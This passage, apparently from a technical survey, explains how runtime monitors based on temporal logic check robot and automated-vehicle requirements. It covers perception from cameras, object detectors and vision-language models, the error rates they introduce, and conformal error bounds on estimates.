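However, nothing in the formula refers to a cup, so a tin of the same width also satisfies it. The region $R$ is a constant that someone measured once, so if a colleague later moves the tray by half a metre, the arm can release the cup above the bare table without violating the formula. It is easier to tell whether the object has left the gripper, because the force normally falls to zero when it does. But a paper cup can slide out of its cardboard sleeve while the fingers keep pressing on the sleeve, and both readings barely change.

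In a factory where a fixture holds the tray in place and a feeder delivers only cups, the formula almost always agrees with the requirement. The drone team's checks on tilt and position were a similar substitute. Such a formula works only while certain facts about the surroundings stay true, and the monitor has no input that would reveal a change in them.

### Defining an object in pixels

A camera could reveal such a change, but its output has no variable for the cup. A 640 by 480 pixel colour image consists of 921,600 numbers, and "this is a cup" would have to be a condition on all of them together.

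Describing an object by its parts does not reduce it to sensor values. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. This description is easy to write in logic, but it leaves out a person who is missing an arm. A condition that covers practically everyone, such as "less than 8 feet tall", also covers dustbins. More fundamentally, "leg" and "torso" have no definition in terms of pixels either, so the formula only replaces one undefined word with others. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem*. Describing a cup as an open container with a handle fails in the same way.

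Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) write in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that if a neural network performs a task that mimics human perception, a formal specification of that task is "very hard, if not impossible" to produce. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) give the reason in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, where they explain that proving a road-user detector correct would require a formal definition of every type of road user. *CAMUS* (2019) adds that the attempt is circular, because to state that a car detected all the pedestrians in an image, one must already know whether the image contains any and where they are. A faultless way of finding that out would make the detector unnecessary.

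This is an argument from difficulty, not a theorem. An obvious objection is that a trained detector is already a precise formula over pixels, with millions of coefficients. But that formula defines what the detector labels as a cup. Checking whether the labels are right requires comparing them with people's judgements, so the standard of correctness is a collection of examples. Salay and Czarnecki require that a person can examine a specification and see which cases it includes, which nobody can do with a detector's coefficients. The argument therefore rules out a definition that an engineer could check by reading it, but not a predicate that is right most of the time.

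Both papers on Embedding Temporal Logic start from this problem. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) applies the claim to objects instead of tasks, arguing that a table is likely to be difficult, if not impossible, to encode precisely over pixels. Its example is a robot that must find a victim while avoiding fire. Even if the robot knows its own position exactly, the positions of the victim and the fire are often unknown and can change. Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a more practical argument. They accept that a detector can supply "the gripper is holding the object", but say that every such module introduces errors and depends on the setting it was built for. This argument is easier to defend because one can test it by measuring how often detectors fail.

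### Requirements that avoid the definition

Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system instead of the network. For an automatic emergency brake they write

$$G\,[\,\text{moving} \Rightarrow dist(x_{AV}, x_{env}) > \Delta\,]$$

where $x_{AV}$ is the car's position, $x_{env}$ the position of an object in its surroundings, and $\Delta$ the minimum distance. The formula applies to every object, so nobody has to define a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki propose much the same under the name *safety envelope*: strengthen the requirement from pedestrians to all objects, and an ordinary program may be able to check it.

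This is a good solution for avoiding collisions, but it does not help with the cup, because the arm has to touch the cup and put it only on the tray. A requirement to approach one object and not another depends on telling the two apart.

The formula also needs a value for $x_{env}$. A simulator stores this value and renders the image from it, which makes simulators useful for testing such specifications. A monitor on a real robot must instead infer the position from the image, and for that it usually needs a learned model again.

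### A surgical monitor without its camera

Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues met this problem while designing a monitor for operations on the oesophagus (*Run-time Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, 2024). The surgeon controls the instruments remotely, sees a magnified picture and feels no resistance when an instrument touches something. The monitor should warn the surgeon when, for example, an instrument moves too fast or comes too close to the aorta.

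The formulas for these two requirements, $G(\textit{speed} < s)$ and $G(\textit{distance} > d)$, look alike. The robot measures the speed of the tool tip, but it has no sensor for the distance to the aorta. The engineer cannot substitute a fixed region, as with the tray, because the tissue moves with every breath and heartbeat and changes as the surgeon cuts. The distance therefore has to be computed from camera images and the robot's position data. The team did not yet have reliable real-time segmentation, which assigns each pixel to an anatomical structure, so its first experiment, which covered two stitches, used only the positions, orientations, velocities and gripper angles of the robot's arms and the surgeon's hand controls.

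Even these formulas partly depend on perception. The check on sewing direction requires the tool tip's coordinate along the wound to keep increasing *until* the knot is tied, but the recorded data contain no variable for a tied knot. The team assumes that one can be detected. The monitor counts an instrument as in view if the instrument's coordinates lie inside the image frame, even though tissue could be covering it.

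The team also has to choose the distance $d$. A warning at zero comes too late, but a warning at 1 cm may sound during safe and necessary work. A good choice would depend on the phase of the operation and the tool's speed and direction, so choosing $d$ would be difficult even with perfect segmentation.

A segmentation network would give the team a variable for the aorta, but the network makes errors, recognises only the structures it was trained on, and cannot detect the aorta when something blocks the view. Better training can reduce the errors, but it does not reveal what is behind an obstacle.

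### How small error rates add up

Suppose a detector reports whether a person is near the arm, and is wrong in 1% of the frames in which nobody is there. The requirement is "never near a person", and a run lasts 300 frames (30 seconds at ten frames per second). If the errors are independent, the probability that a safe run has no false alarm is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, so the monitor raises at least one false alarm in about 95% of safe runs. To reduce this to 5%, the detector would have to be wrong in only about one such frame in 5,800.

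"Eventually" has the reverse problem. If the predicate "the cup is on the tray" has the same error rate, the monitor wrongly reports success in about 95% of the runs in which the cup never arrives, and a three-valued monitor never withdraws that verdict. Taking minimums and maximums does not increase a bounded measurement error, but an error rate does not bound the error in a single frame.

*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) gives a logic for working out which requirements a monitor can still check when its input is faulty. The paper distinguishes repeated, lost, reordered and incorrect states. Repeated or reordered frames do not affect the requirement "never near a person", but a lost frame can hide a violation. A detection error produces a frame with wrong content, which can either hide a violation or create a false one.

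A common remedy is to raise the alarm only after three consecutive detections, written in past-time logic as $\boxdot_{[0,2]}\,\textit{near}$. Three consecutive frames are all wrong with probability $0.01^3$, or one in a million. A run of 300 frames contains 298 such triples, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 298 in a million, or about 0.03%.

The three-frame rule adds a delay of two frames, or 0.2 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 30 cm. It is also more vulnerable to missed detections. If the detector misses a person in 10% of frames, a single-frame rule misses someone who is near the arm for exactly three frames with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, but the three-frame rule misses them with probability $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%. A rule that tolerates gaps is less sensitive to missed detections. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) treats a false detection as persistent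 if it is present in at least 10 of 15 frames, which span half a second of video, roughly the time in which a vehicle would have to react.

Waiting to rule out a false alarm can have serious consequences. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the accident in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software treated the pedestrian as a new object each time its classification of her changed, so it lost her previous path and did not predict the collision. It detected the danger about a second before impact, but a feature called action suppression then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added the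 feature to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms.

The three-frame calculation also depends on independent errors. In locating an oncoming car, *The missing link* (2021) contrasts errors due to rain or snow, which can count as independent, with errors due to a car surface that reflects badly, which recur in every frame. Suppose the detector mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, and the coat is in view in one run out of a hundred. If the detector is wrong in every frame of that run and in no others, its error rate per frame is again 1%. Only 1% of runs then have a false alarm, instead of 95%, but the three-frame rule prevents none of them. The error rate per frame is therefore not enough to predict how often a monitor will be wrong.

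Missed detections also do more harm when they come in a row. In tests with an automated car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate above about 75% did not prevent more collisions, and that the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system that loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses and crashes into it after five more. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, fourteen misses in a row would almost never happen, so the realistic danger is a persistent cause such as glare.

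### New concepts need new modules

A person detector cannot evaluate the predicate "the gripper is holding the cup", and in an example from Kapoor and colleagues, a module that detects "holding" may not be enough to detect "dropping". Temporal logic can express part of the definition of a drop, "held at the previous step and not held now", but this condition is also true when the arm has set the cup down properly. To distinguish the two cases, the monitor needs another perceptual predicate for whether the cup is resting on something.

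Each new module needs labelled examples and a measurement of its own error rate. If a formula uses four predicates and each is independently wrong in 1% of frames, at least one is wrong in about 4% of frames. Logics over bounding boxes make spatial relations easier to express, but they can refer only to the kinds of object the detector recognises.

A general model that answers questions about images can still need a separate module to recognise objects. *TrySee* (2026) tested a vision-language model that plans robot tasks in specialised domains and checks whether each step succeeded. On these yes-or-no checks, the model alone was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Its accuracy improved greatly once a dedicated vision module identified the objects for it. ETL replaces the module with a reference image, which is less work but fails if the encoder gives different situations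 overlapping embeddings.

### Objects out of sight

While the arm lowers the cup, the gripper may block the camera's view of it. For several frames, the image looks the same whether the cup is in the gripper or on the floor, so even a detector that never misreads an image cannot tell which is true. A monitor that treats "not visible" as "not held" raises an alarm whenever the gripper blocks the view, while one that treats it as "held" misses any drop that happens behind the gripper.

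The predicate itself therefore needs a third value, "unknown". This differs from the verdict "undecided", which the monitor gives when the present is known but the verdict depends on what happens next. A predicate can stay unknown even after the run has ended. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) extends the three-valued monitor so that it does not report a wrong verdict when it cannot observe some of the predicates. When resources are limited, the monitor can also select which predicates to observe, which on a robot could mean turning a camera.

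Assumptions about the robot can sometimes make up for missing observations. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022) combines such assumptions with input values that are missing or imprecise. Suppose the camera shows the cup in the gripper at steps 3 and 7 but cannot see it in between. If the arm needs more than four steps to pick up a dropped cup, the cup must have been in the gripper the whole time. If instead the gripper is empty at step 7 and never came near the tray, the requirement was violated, although the monitor cannot tell at which step.

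Gogoladze and colleagues treat visibility as a separate requirement. They list "instrument completely out of view" as a condition for a warning, because nobody can guarantee the patient's safety while the instruments are out of sight.

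## Monitors that reason over labels from detectors and vision-language models

The most direct way to connect a temporal formula to a camera is to put an object detector between them. For each frame, the detector outputs one record per object, containing a class such as "car" or "cup", a confidence between 0 and 1, and a bounding box (a rectangle around the object in the image). A tracker adds an identity number (ID) that should stay with the same object from frame to frame. The monitor evaluates its formulas over these records and does not use the pixels.

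Signal temporal logic is a poor fit for detector output because it needs a fixed set of signals, while the number of objects changes from frame to frame, so a formula written for two cars does not cover a third. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Adel Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, solves this by quantifying over objects, which makes it a first-order logic. A formula can then require something of every object in a frame or of at least one. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues built *PerceMon* (2021), a monitor that runs alongside the detector and checks formulas in an extension of TQTL with operators on bounding boxes. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea further into Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) and presents a tool that checks recorded data.

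### A formula over detections

Take the requirement that a car detected with high confidence must still be detected in the next two frames, unless it leaves the image. In STPL one can write it as

$$G\,\forall a@x.\Big(\big(C(a)=\textit{car} \wedge P(a)>0.8 \wedge \textit{inside}(a)\big) \Rightarrow G\big(\mathcal{F}-x\le 2 \Rightarrow \exists b.\,(b=a \wedge C(b)=\textit{car} \wedge P(b)>0.7)\big)\Big)$$

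This closely follows a pedestrian formula by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, with the condition *inside* taken from Balakrishnan and colleagues. Its parts work as follows:

- $\forall a@x$ goes through the objects in the current frame, calls each one $a$ in turn, and stores the frame number as $x$. Storing it is called *freezing* the frame.
- $C(a)$ and $P(a)$ are the class and confidence of $a$ in frame $x$.
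- $\textit{inside}(a)$ is true if every side of the box is at least a chosen number of pixels from the edge of the image. It stands in for "unless it leaves the image", since a car far enough from the edge cannot leave within two frames.
- $\mathcal{F}$ is the number of the frame under evaluation, so $\mathcal{F}-x\le 2$ limits the inner "always" to frame $x$ and the two after it.
- $\exists b.\,(b=a \wedge \dots)$ requires the current frame to contain an object with the same ID that is still a car, with confidence above 0.7.

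Suppose car number 7 has confidence 0.85 in frame 10 and 0.74 in frame 11, and is missing from frame 12. No object in frame 12 can serve as $b$, so the trace violates the formula. The monitor must wait for frames 11 and 12 to decide whether frame 10 meets the requirement. PerceMon therefore buffers as many frames as the formula refers to.

Freezing also allows a formula to compare an object with its state in an earlier frame. In $P(b) < 0.9 \times P(a)$, the confidence of $b$ comes from the current frame and that of $a$ from the frozen one, so the condition is true if confidence has fallen by more than a tenth. Ordinary STL cannot keep an earlier value for such a comparison.

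Balakrishnan and colleagues' own version requires any object detected well inside the image with confidence above 0.8 to have been present in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. The monitor can check this immediately, but a violation is not always a fault. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the detector recognises her at once, her appearance violates the formula because she was not in the previous frame.

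### Operators on boxes

TQTL can refer to the coordinates of a box but, unlike STPL, cannot treat the box as a region. In STPL, $\sigma(a)$ is the set of points in $a$'s box, and there are operators for the intersection, union and complement of such sets. A formula can require that a set is not empty or compare the areas of two sets. STPL also has versions of the temporal operators for regions. A spatial "always" intersects an object's boxes over several frames, leaving the part of the image that the object covered throughout, and a spatial "eventually" takes their union.

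Overlap is a good test of a tracker because an object cannot jump across the image between two frames. Balakrishnan and colleagues require each box to overlap by at least 30% with the box that had the same ID one frame earlier. Their printed formula is much weaker. For each object $a$ in the current frame, it requires only that there is an object $b$ in the previous frame such that, *if* $b$ has the same ID as $a$, the boxes overlap. Any $b$ with a different ID satisfies this condition, so the formula cannot fail once the previous frame contains one such object. Requiring both the same ID and the overlap fixes this, but the formula then also fails for every newly arrived object. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that STPL formulas are complex even for experts, and they have worked on a simpler language that a program can translate into STPL.

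### What the checks found

To test their formulas, Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran SqueezeDet, an object detector, on six consecutive frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving videos. They added the IDs by hand and note that some do not follow the same object throughout. The table shows the detections in one part of the image.

| Frame | ID 2 | Left and right edge | ID 3 | Left and right edge |
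|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist, 0.75 | 479–690 | pedestrian, 0.63 | 522–632 |
| 1 | cyclist, 0.57 | 493–699 | (elsewhere) | |
| 2 | pedestrian, 0.65 | 511–724 | (elsewhere) | |
| 3 | cyclist, 0.59 | 493–705 | pedestrian, 0.72 | 541–649 |
| 4 | pedestrian, 0.80 | 551–658 | (none) | |
| 5 | cyclist, 0.62 | 506–695 | pedestrian, 0.68 | 552–669 |

One of the team's requirements is that an object never changes class once classified. Object 2 violates it in frame 2 and again in frame 4, but the boxes suggest different causes. In frame 2 the box has hardly moved or changed size, so the detector probably gave the same object a new class. In frame 4 the box is half as wide and nearly coincides with the one that had ID 3 a frame earlier, so ID 2 has passed to a different detection.

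The overlap test finds another fault of this kind between frames 0 and 1. ID 3 jumps about 350 pixels to the right, so its two boxes do not overlap. Its new box overlaps by 81% with the frame 0 box of a pedestrian who then had ID 4. This pedestrian therefore never disappeared, although a formula that matches objects by ID reports a disappearance.

Formulas that match objects by ID can also miss a fault. In the Uber accident, the software treated the pedestrian as a new object whenever her classification changed. If each new object received a new ID, then no ID ever changed class, and the tracking output would have satisfied the class requirement. It would probably have violated the requirement that objects persist, because each old ID would have vanished mid-scene. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest matching objects by overlapping boxes when IDs are unreliable, although this makes the formulas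 longer.

The largest set of faults they report is in KITTI's own labels, which people had made for training and testing. Their formula requires that when a confidently detected object disappears far from the edge of the image, another object is hiding it. The team used it to check the label "largely occluded" and found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 video sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the tool took less than two seconds to find three frames in which a car's label did not fit the others. The paper does not report how many of the flagged labels across the 17 sequences were wrong. Some may be correct, because an unlabelled wall or tree can hide a car, and the formula then finds nothing that could be hiding it.

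In *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, Yang and Deshmukh show six frames in which pedestrians' bounding boxes disappear, partly because something blocks the view. They write that monitors built with PerceMon can detect such occlusions before they happen. This is plausible when two boxes are moving towards each other, but their project poster gives no measurements.

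### What the checks cost

Balakrishnan and colleagues measured how long live monitoring takes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the YOLO detector and a tracker supplying the records. For each new frame, the monitor took about 7 microseconds with two objects in view and about 0.6 milliseconds with ten. At ten frames per second, a monitor has 100 milliseconds per frame, so evaluating the logic took less than 1% of the available time. They report these times but not how many detector faults the monitor found.

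The cost rises quickly with more objects and longer formulas. If a formula has three nested object variables, the monitor may have to try every combination of three objects, so doubling the number of objects can multiply the work by eight. Hekmatnejad and colleagues measured this on 25 frames with their occlusion formula:

| Objects per frame | Time for 25 frames |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 s |
| 10 | 0.44 s |
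| 20 | 2.4 s |
| 40 | 20 s |

Frozen frames add to the monitor's running time, because it has to compare each frame with later ones. For a formula requiring every box to stay exactly where it was, the time rose from 16 seconds for 100 frames to 64 seconds for 200. A formula without frozen frames, which only required objects to remain inside a given rectangle, took 0.008 seconds for 200 frames. A robot arm at a table usually sees few objects and needs only short formulas, so the detector will normally take much longer than the monitor.

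### Checking the perception system or the robot

All the formulas so far concern the perception system. They need no ground truth because they check the detector's outputs for contradictions. If the detector labels an object a cyclist in one frame and a pedestrian in the next, at least one label is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

A detector can be wrong without contradicting itself. If it labels a coat on a hook as a person in every frame, its records are consistent, and an object it never detects leaves no record to check. Comparing sensors helps in some cases. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring every three-dimensional box to contain at least one lidar point, where a laser scanner measured a surface. They also require that a car approaching from ahead was already present in the previous frame. In an example from the nuScenes driving data, a car visible to the camera had no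 lidar points and therefore no label in one frame, but had both in the next. Its late appearance violated this second requirement, which exposed the earlier omission.

A formula about the robot's behaviour uses the same records but trusts them. The half-metre rule becomes

$$G\,\forall p.\,\big(C(p)=\textit{person} \Rightarrow d(p) > 0.5\big)$$

where $d(p)$ is the distance in metres between the arm and the person, measured for instance with a depth camera. If the detector misses the person, no $p$ exists to violate the rule, and the monitor reports that all is well. For "eventually there is a cup on the tray", the dangerous error is a false detection instead. The quantifier therefore determines which detector error matters more, and an engineer should set the detector's confidence threshold accordingly.

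A monitor can run both kinds of formula together. Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out that a violation by the whole system is meaningful only under certain assumptions, which can also be written as formulas. A monitor could treat its verdict on the arm as unknown in any frame where the records for people are inconsistent. This would catch a person whom the detector finds only intermittently, but would still miss one it never finds.

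Bounding boxes also capture spatial relations only crudely. A monitor might check "the cup is on the tray" by testing whether the cup's box intersects the tray's box, but the boxes also intersect when the arm holds the cup between the camera and the tray. An engineer could add depth measurements and more conditions, or use a model that can directly answer whether the cup is on the tray.

### Asking a question instead of detecting an object

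A vision-language model (VLM) can evaluate a predicate phrased as a question, such as "Is the cup on the tray?" Its yes-or-no answer becomes the predicate's truth value in that frame. The model usually also provides a confidence, such as the probability it assigns to "yes". The monitor evaluates the formula, including its temporal operators, outside the model. Some monitors instead have no formula and use a VLM only to judge whether a run is failing.

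The method comes largely from video search. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (Choi, Goel and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that finds scenes matching a temporal formula, such as "a school-zone sign and children are in view until the sign disappears". For each frame, a perception model gives every predicate a confidence. The system builds an automaton with one state for every combination of true and false predicates and uses the confidences as transition probabilities. A model checker then computes the probability that the video satisfies the formula.

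For example, under the cup requirement, *holding* $U$ *onTray*, a frame satisfies the formula if *onTray* is true, violates it if neither predicate is true, and otherwise lets the run continue, as in the three-valued monitor. The last three columns give the probabilities of these outcomes, assuming the run has reached that frame.

| Frame | Confidence in *holding* | Confidence in *onTray* | Satisfied | Violated | Continues |
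|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The run satisfies the formula in frame 2 with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and in frame 3 with probability $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.324$, for a total of about 0.77. The probability of a violation is 0.22, even though in every frame the model assigned fairly high probability to a state consistent with a successful delivery. Over hundreds of frames, this uncertainty would make almost every run look like a violation.

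Choi and colleagues limit this accumulation by calibrating the confidences. They set confidences below a lower threshold to 0 and those above an upper threshold to 1, and they adjust the rest with an S-shaped curve fitted to the model's measured accuracy. If the upper threshold in the example were 0.85, both values of 0.9 would become 1, and the probability of satisfaction would rise to 0.9. However, a mistake made with high confidence is then treated as certain.

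Multiplying probabilities across frames is also correct only if the errors are independent, which calibration does not ensure. Suppose that, because of a reflection, the model assigns a 30% probability to the cup being on the tray in each of three consecutive frames. The automaton then computes the probability of "eventually on the tray" as $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. If the reflection causes the same error in all three frames, they provide no more evidence than one frame, and 30% would be the better estimate.

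### Accuracy depends on the perception model

Choi and colleagues compared object detectors and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, keeping the temporal reasoning the same. They did not test a VLM that answers questions. The table gives F1 scores for formulas of the form "A until B". F1 combines the share of returned frames that are correct with the share of correct frames that the system returned. Unlike the usual "until", theirs also requires B to stay true afterwards.

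| Perception model | Composed from still images | Waymo driving videos | nuScenes driving videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.30 | not reported | not reported |
| CLIP | 0.60 | not reported | not reported |
| YOLOv8, smallest version | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, largest version | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

On the Waymo videos, changing the detector raised the score from 0.20 to 0.83. Replacing GPT-4 with temporal logic for reasoning over time had a smaller effect, improving scores on the driving data by 9 to 15%. The advantage of temporal logic was clearer on long videos. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply on videos longer than about 1,000 seconds, while the temporal-logic automaton's accuracy stayed steady up to 2,400 seconds. This is a good reason to use logic rather than a language model for reasoning over time, although newer language models would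 probably do better than GPT-4.

Grounding DINO and CLIP accept any phrase, whereas YOLO and Mask R-CNN recognise a fixed list of classes. This *open vocabulary* is the main attraction of VLMs for robots. An engineer who needs to check "the cup is upright" can write the question instead of collecting labelled examples and training a new module. In this comparison, though, both open-vocabulary models scored lower on "until" than the best fixed-class detectors. CLIP also scored only 0.12 on "A and B", which requires two things in the same frame. The models predate 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current VLMs, but they are a reason to measure accuracy on each new predicate before relying on it. With an open vocabulary, the model also determines what a predicate means, such as whether a cup that sticks out over the edge counts as "on the tray".

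Some predicates also need more than one frame. Choi and colleagues report that their system handles "man on a horse" well but has difficulty with "man falling from a horse". Similarly, a single image may not show whether a cup is falling or the arm is lowering it. Later systems give a VLM short windows of consecutive frames. *NeuS-QA* (2025) uses the resulting automaton to answer questions about long videos, and *We'll Fix it in Post* (2025) uses one to check whether a generated video follows its prompt.

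### Too many questions

Finding a scene in a recorded video can take minutes, but a monitor has to keep up with the robot. Liang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *RT-NeuS*, report that the approach of *NeuS-QA* can take up to 130 times as long as simply giving the video to a VLM. The reason is the number of questions:

$$\text{time} = \text{windows} \times \text{predicates} \times \text{time per question}$$

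With ten windows per second, four predicates and 0.2 seconds per question, a monitor would need eight seconds of computation for every second of robot motion.

Liang and colleagues reduce two of these factors. Their system processes the images of each window once and then evaluates all predicates together, which in the example would cut eight seconds to about two if a joint evaluation takes as long as one question. It also skips windows by using CLIP to discard frames that match none of the predicates, and then those that look nearly the same as an earlier frame. Together these steps made the system up to 13 times faster on an H200, a data-centre processor that few robots could carry.

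Skipping frames is riskier for a monitor than for a search. A cup may slip out of the gripper while the image as a whole barely changes, and the team notes that CLIP misses fine changes in pose or contact. To compensate, the monitor also runs the VLM on the two frames on either side of each selected one. A skipped frame gets the labels of the last selected frame unless CLIP classed it as irrelevant, in which case all its predicates are set to false. This default hides any violation of "never near a person" in that frame and can create a false violation of "always holding the cup".

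A monitor can also make fewer queries by using the formula to order its checks. For *holding* $U$ *onTray*, it can first check whether the cup is on the tray. If it is, the verdict is final and the monitor can skip the query about the gripper. This saves little during the carry itself, when the cup is not yet on the tray and the monitor has to check both conditions in every frame.

### Contradictory answers

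A VLM can answer "yes" both when asked whether the gripper is holding the cup and when asked whether the gripper is empty. It may also change its answer when the engineer rewords the question. The consistency checks for detectors apply here too. The formula $G\,\neg(\textit{holding} \wedge \textit{empty})$ can be checked without ground truth, and a violation shows that at least one answer is wrong. Another formula could rule out answers that place the cup on the tray, then on the floor, then back on the tray within three frames, which is physically impossible at ten frames per second. Each check for contradictory answers requires an additional question per window, and neither kind of check detects errors when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

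Confidence values need checking as well. If a VLM is 95% confident in each of a thousand answers and 700 are correct, a calibrated monitor should treat that confidence as 70%. The correction must be fitted to images like those the robot will see, since one fitted to street scenes may be wrong for a camera on a gripper. Calibration cannot make an uninformative model useful. In *TrySee*, one VLM was right about half the time on yes-or-no checks. If its confidence was unrelated to its accuracy, calibration would assign about 50% confidence to every answer.

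Even a well-calibrated confidence is only the probability that the answer is yes. A confidence of 0.7 that a person is "near" the arm may mean that the person is at the edge of what counts as near, or that the image is blurred. The confidence depends on distance only in the first case, so a controller cannot use it as a safety margin.

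## Estimating physical quantities from images with a guaranteed error margin

Hoxha and colleagues define the predicates over physical quantities, as in ordinary signal temporal logic, so that a controller gets a margin in physical units. They train a network to estimate the predicates' robustness from recent images. Conformal calibration supplies an error margin, which the monitor subtracts from the estimate to get a lower bound. If the lower bound is zero or more, the monitor certifies that the requirement holds. If it is negative, the monitor reports "uncertain", because a negative lower bound does not prove a violation.

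### Earlier monitors, one formula at a time

Most earlier work on conformal monitoring of signal temporal logic starts from a known state and predicts violations before they happen. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, train a network to continue a trajectory from the part observed so far. They allow for the network's errors in two ways:

- The *direct* method computes the formula's robustness on the predicted trajectory and calibrates the error in that one number.
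- The *indirect* method puts a margin around every predicted state and computes the formula's worst case within those margins.

The indirect method shows which part of a formula is at risk, but all its margins must hold at once. Lindemann and colleagues ensure this with a *union bound*, which divides the tolerated error rate by the number of margins. With 200 future steps and a 5% overall error rate, each margin may fail in only 0.025% of cases, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct method.

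The team tested both methods on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above a minimum altitude for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs, all the flights that either method certified, out of 100 test flights, stayed above the minimum, but the indirect method gave lower robustness estimates. The team had only 200 calibration runs for a simulated car, so it tested only the direct method on the car.

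In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) avoid the union bound by giving each calibration run a single score. In one version, the score is the largest error over all predicates and time steps, after dividing each error by a typical size for that predicate and step. If the largest error is within the margin, so are all the others. Hoxha and colleagues later used the same idea for images.

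Two other studies come close to what a camera-based monitor needs. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) predict from incomplete, noisy measurements whether a system will reach an unsafe state. On six simulated systems, estimating the full state first tended to work better than predicting the answer directly. However, each monitor covers only one fixed safety property. In *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022) predict an interval for the robustness of any formula in signal temporal logic. They train one monitor per formula and can join monitors with "and" and "or" without retraining, but the input is the system's true state. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) continues this work and also takes the state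 as input.

Hoxha and colleagues want a monitor that uses only images and covers a family of formulas after being trained and calibrated once. An operator could then change the specification between missions without training a new network.

### What the network predicts

The family, or *fragment*, contains every formula that combines *temporal atoms* from a list, called the dictionary, using "and" and "or". In the experiments, each atom applies one past-time operator to one predicate. For example, $\boxdot_{[0,4]}\,\textit{clear}$ requires enough clearance at the current step and the four before it. With seven predicates, five time windows and two operators ("throughout the window" and "at some time in the window"), the dictionary has 70 atoms.

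The *semantic basis* is the list of robustness values of these atoms at the current step. One version of the monitor uses a network trained to predict all 70 values. The other version, the *rolling monitor*, predicts only the seven current predicate values, stores them at each step, and computes the temporal operators from the stored values.

Suppose the clearance margins at the last three steps were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 m. The rolling monitor estimates each margin as it occurs and takes the minimum of the three estimates to evaluate "clear throughout". The semantic-basis monitor has one output for this atom, which should be 0.4 m, and another for "clear at some time", which should be 0.9 m.

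The rolling monitor's network has an easier task because it predicts fewer numbers and each concerns only the present. Both networks receive the last four frames, but some atoms depend on the last 16 steps, so the semantic-basis network has to infer part of the past from the current positions and motion of people and vehicles.

The rolling monitor can also evaluate more formulas. The longest window spans 17 steps, so the monitor stores $7 \times 17 = 119$ values. With these, it can evaluate any past-time formula over the seven predicates that looks back no further than that window, including nested ones such as "at some time in the last nine steps, the robot had been clear for five steps in a row". The semantic-basis monitor cannot evaluate this formula unless its dictionary contains a suitable atom.

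### Why the semantic basis is minimal

A smaller prediction target might be easier to learn, so Hoxha and colleagues ask how little the network can predict and still support every formula in the fragment. They require each formula to have a *decoder*, a function that computes its robustness from the network's outputs, with two properties:

- It is *monotone*: raising an input never lowers the result.
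- It is *1-Lipschitz*: if no input changes by more than some amount, the result does not change by more than that amount either.

They prove that the semantic basis is the minimum representation that supports the fragment, in the sense that one can compute the basis from any other representation that supports the fragment.

Minimum and maximum are monotone and 1-Lipschitz, and so is any combination of them. A decoder for a formula can therefore follow the formula's structure, taking the minimum of the atoms' values for "and" and the maximum for "or", so the semantic basis is sufficient. It is also necessary. Each atom is itself a formula in the fragment, so any representation that supports the fragment must have a decoder for each atom, and those decoders together compute the semantic basis.

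The necessity argument applies to any decoder. The two properties matter because the network's outputs contain errors. If they were not required, one could pack 70 numbers into a single number by interleaving their digits, and a tiny error in the packed number could change a decoded value enormously.

The minimum refers to information, not to how many numbers the network predicts. Here the semantic basis has 70 numbers and the rolling monitor's history has 119, but with nine time windows instead of five, the semantic basis would have 126. The theorem also does not show that the semantic basis is easier to learn. A pedestrian's current position may be easier for a network to estimate than how close he came during the last 17 steps.

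### One calibration for every formula

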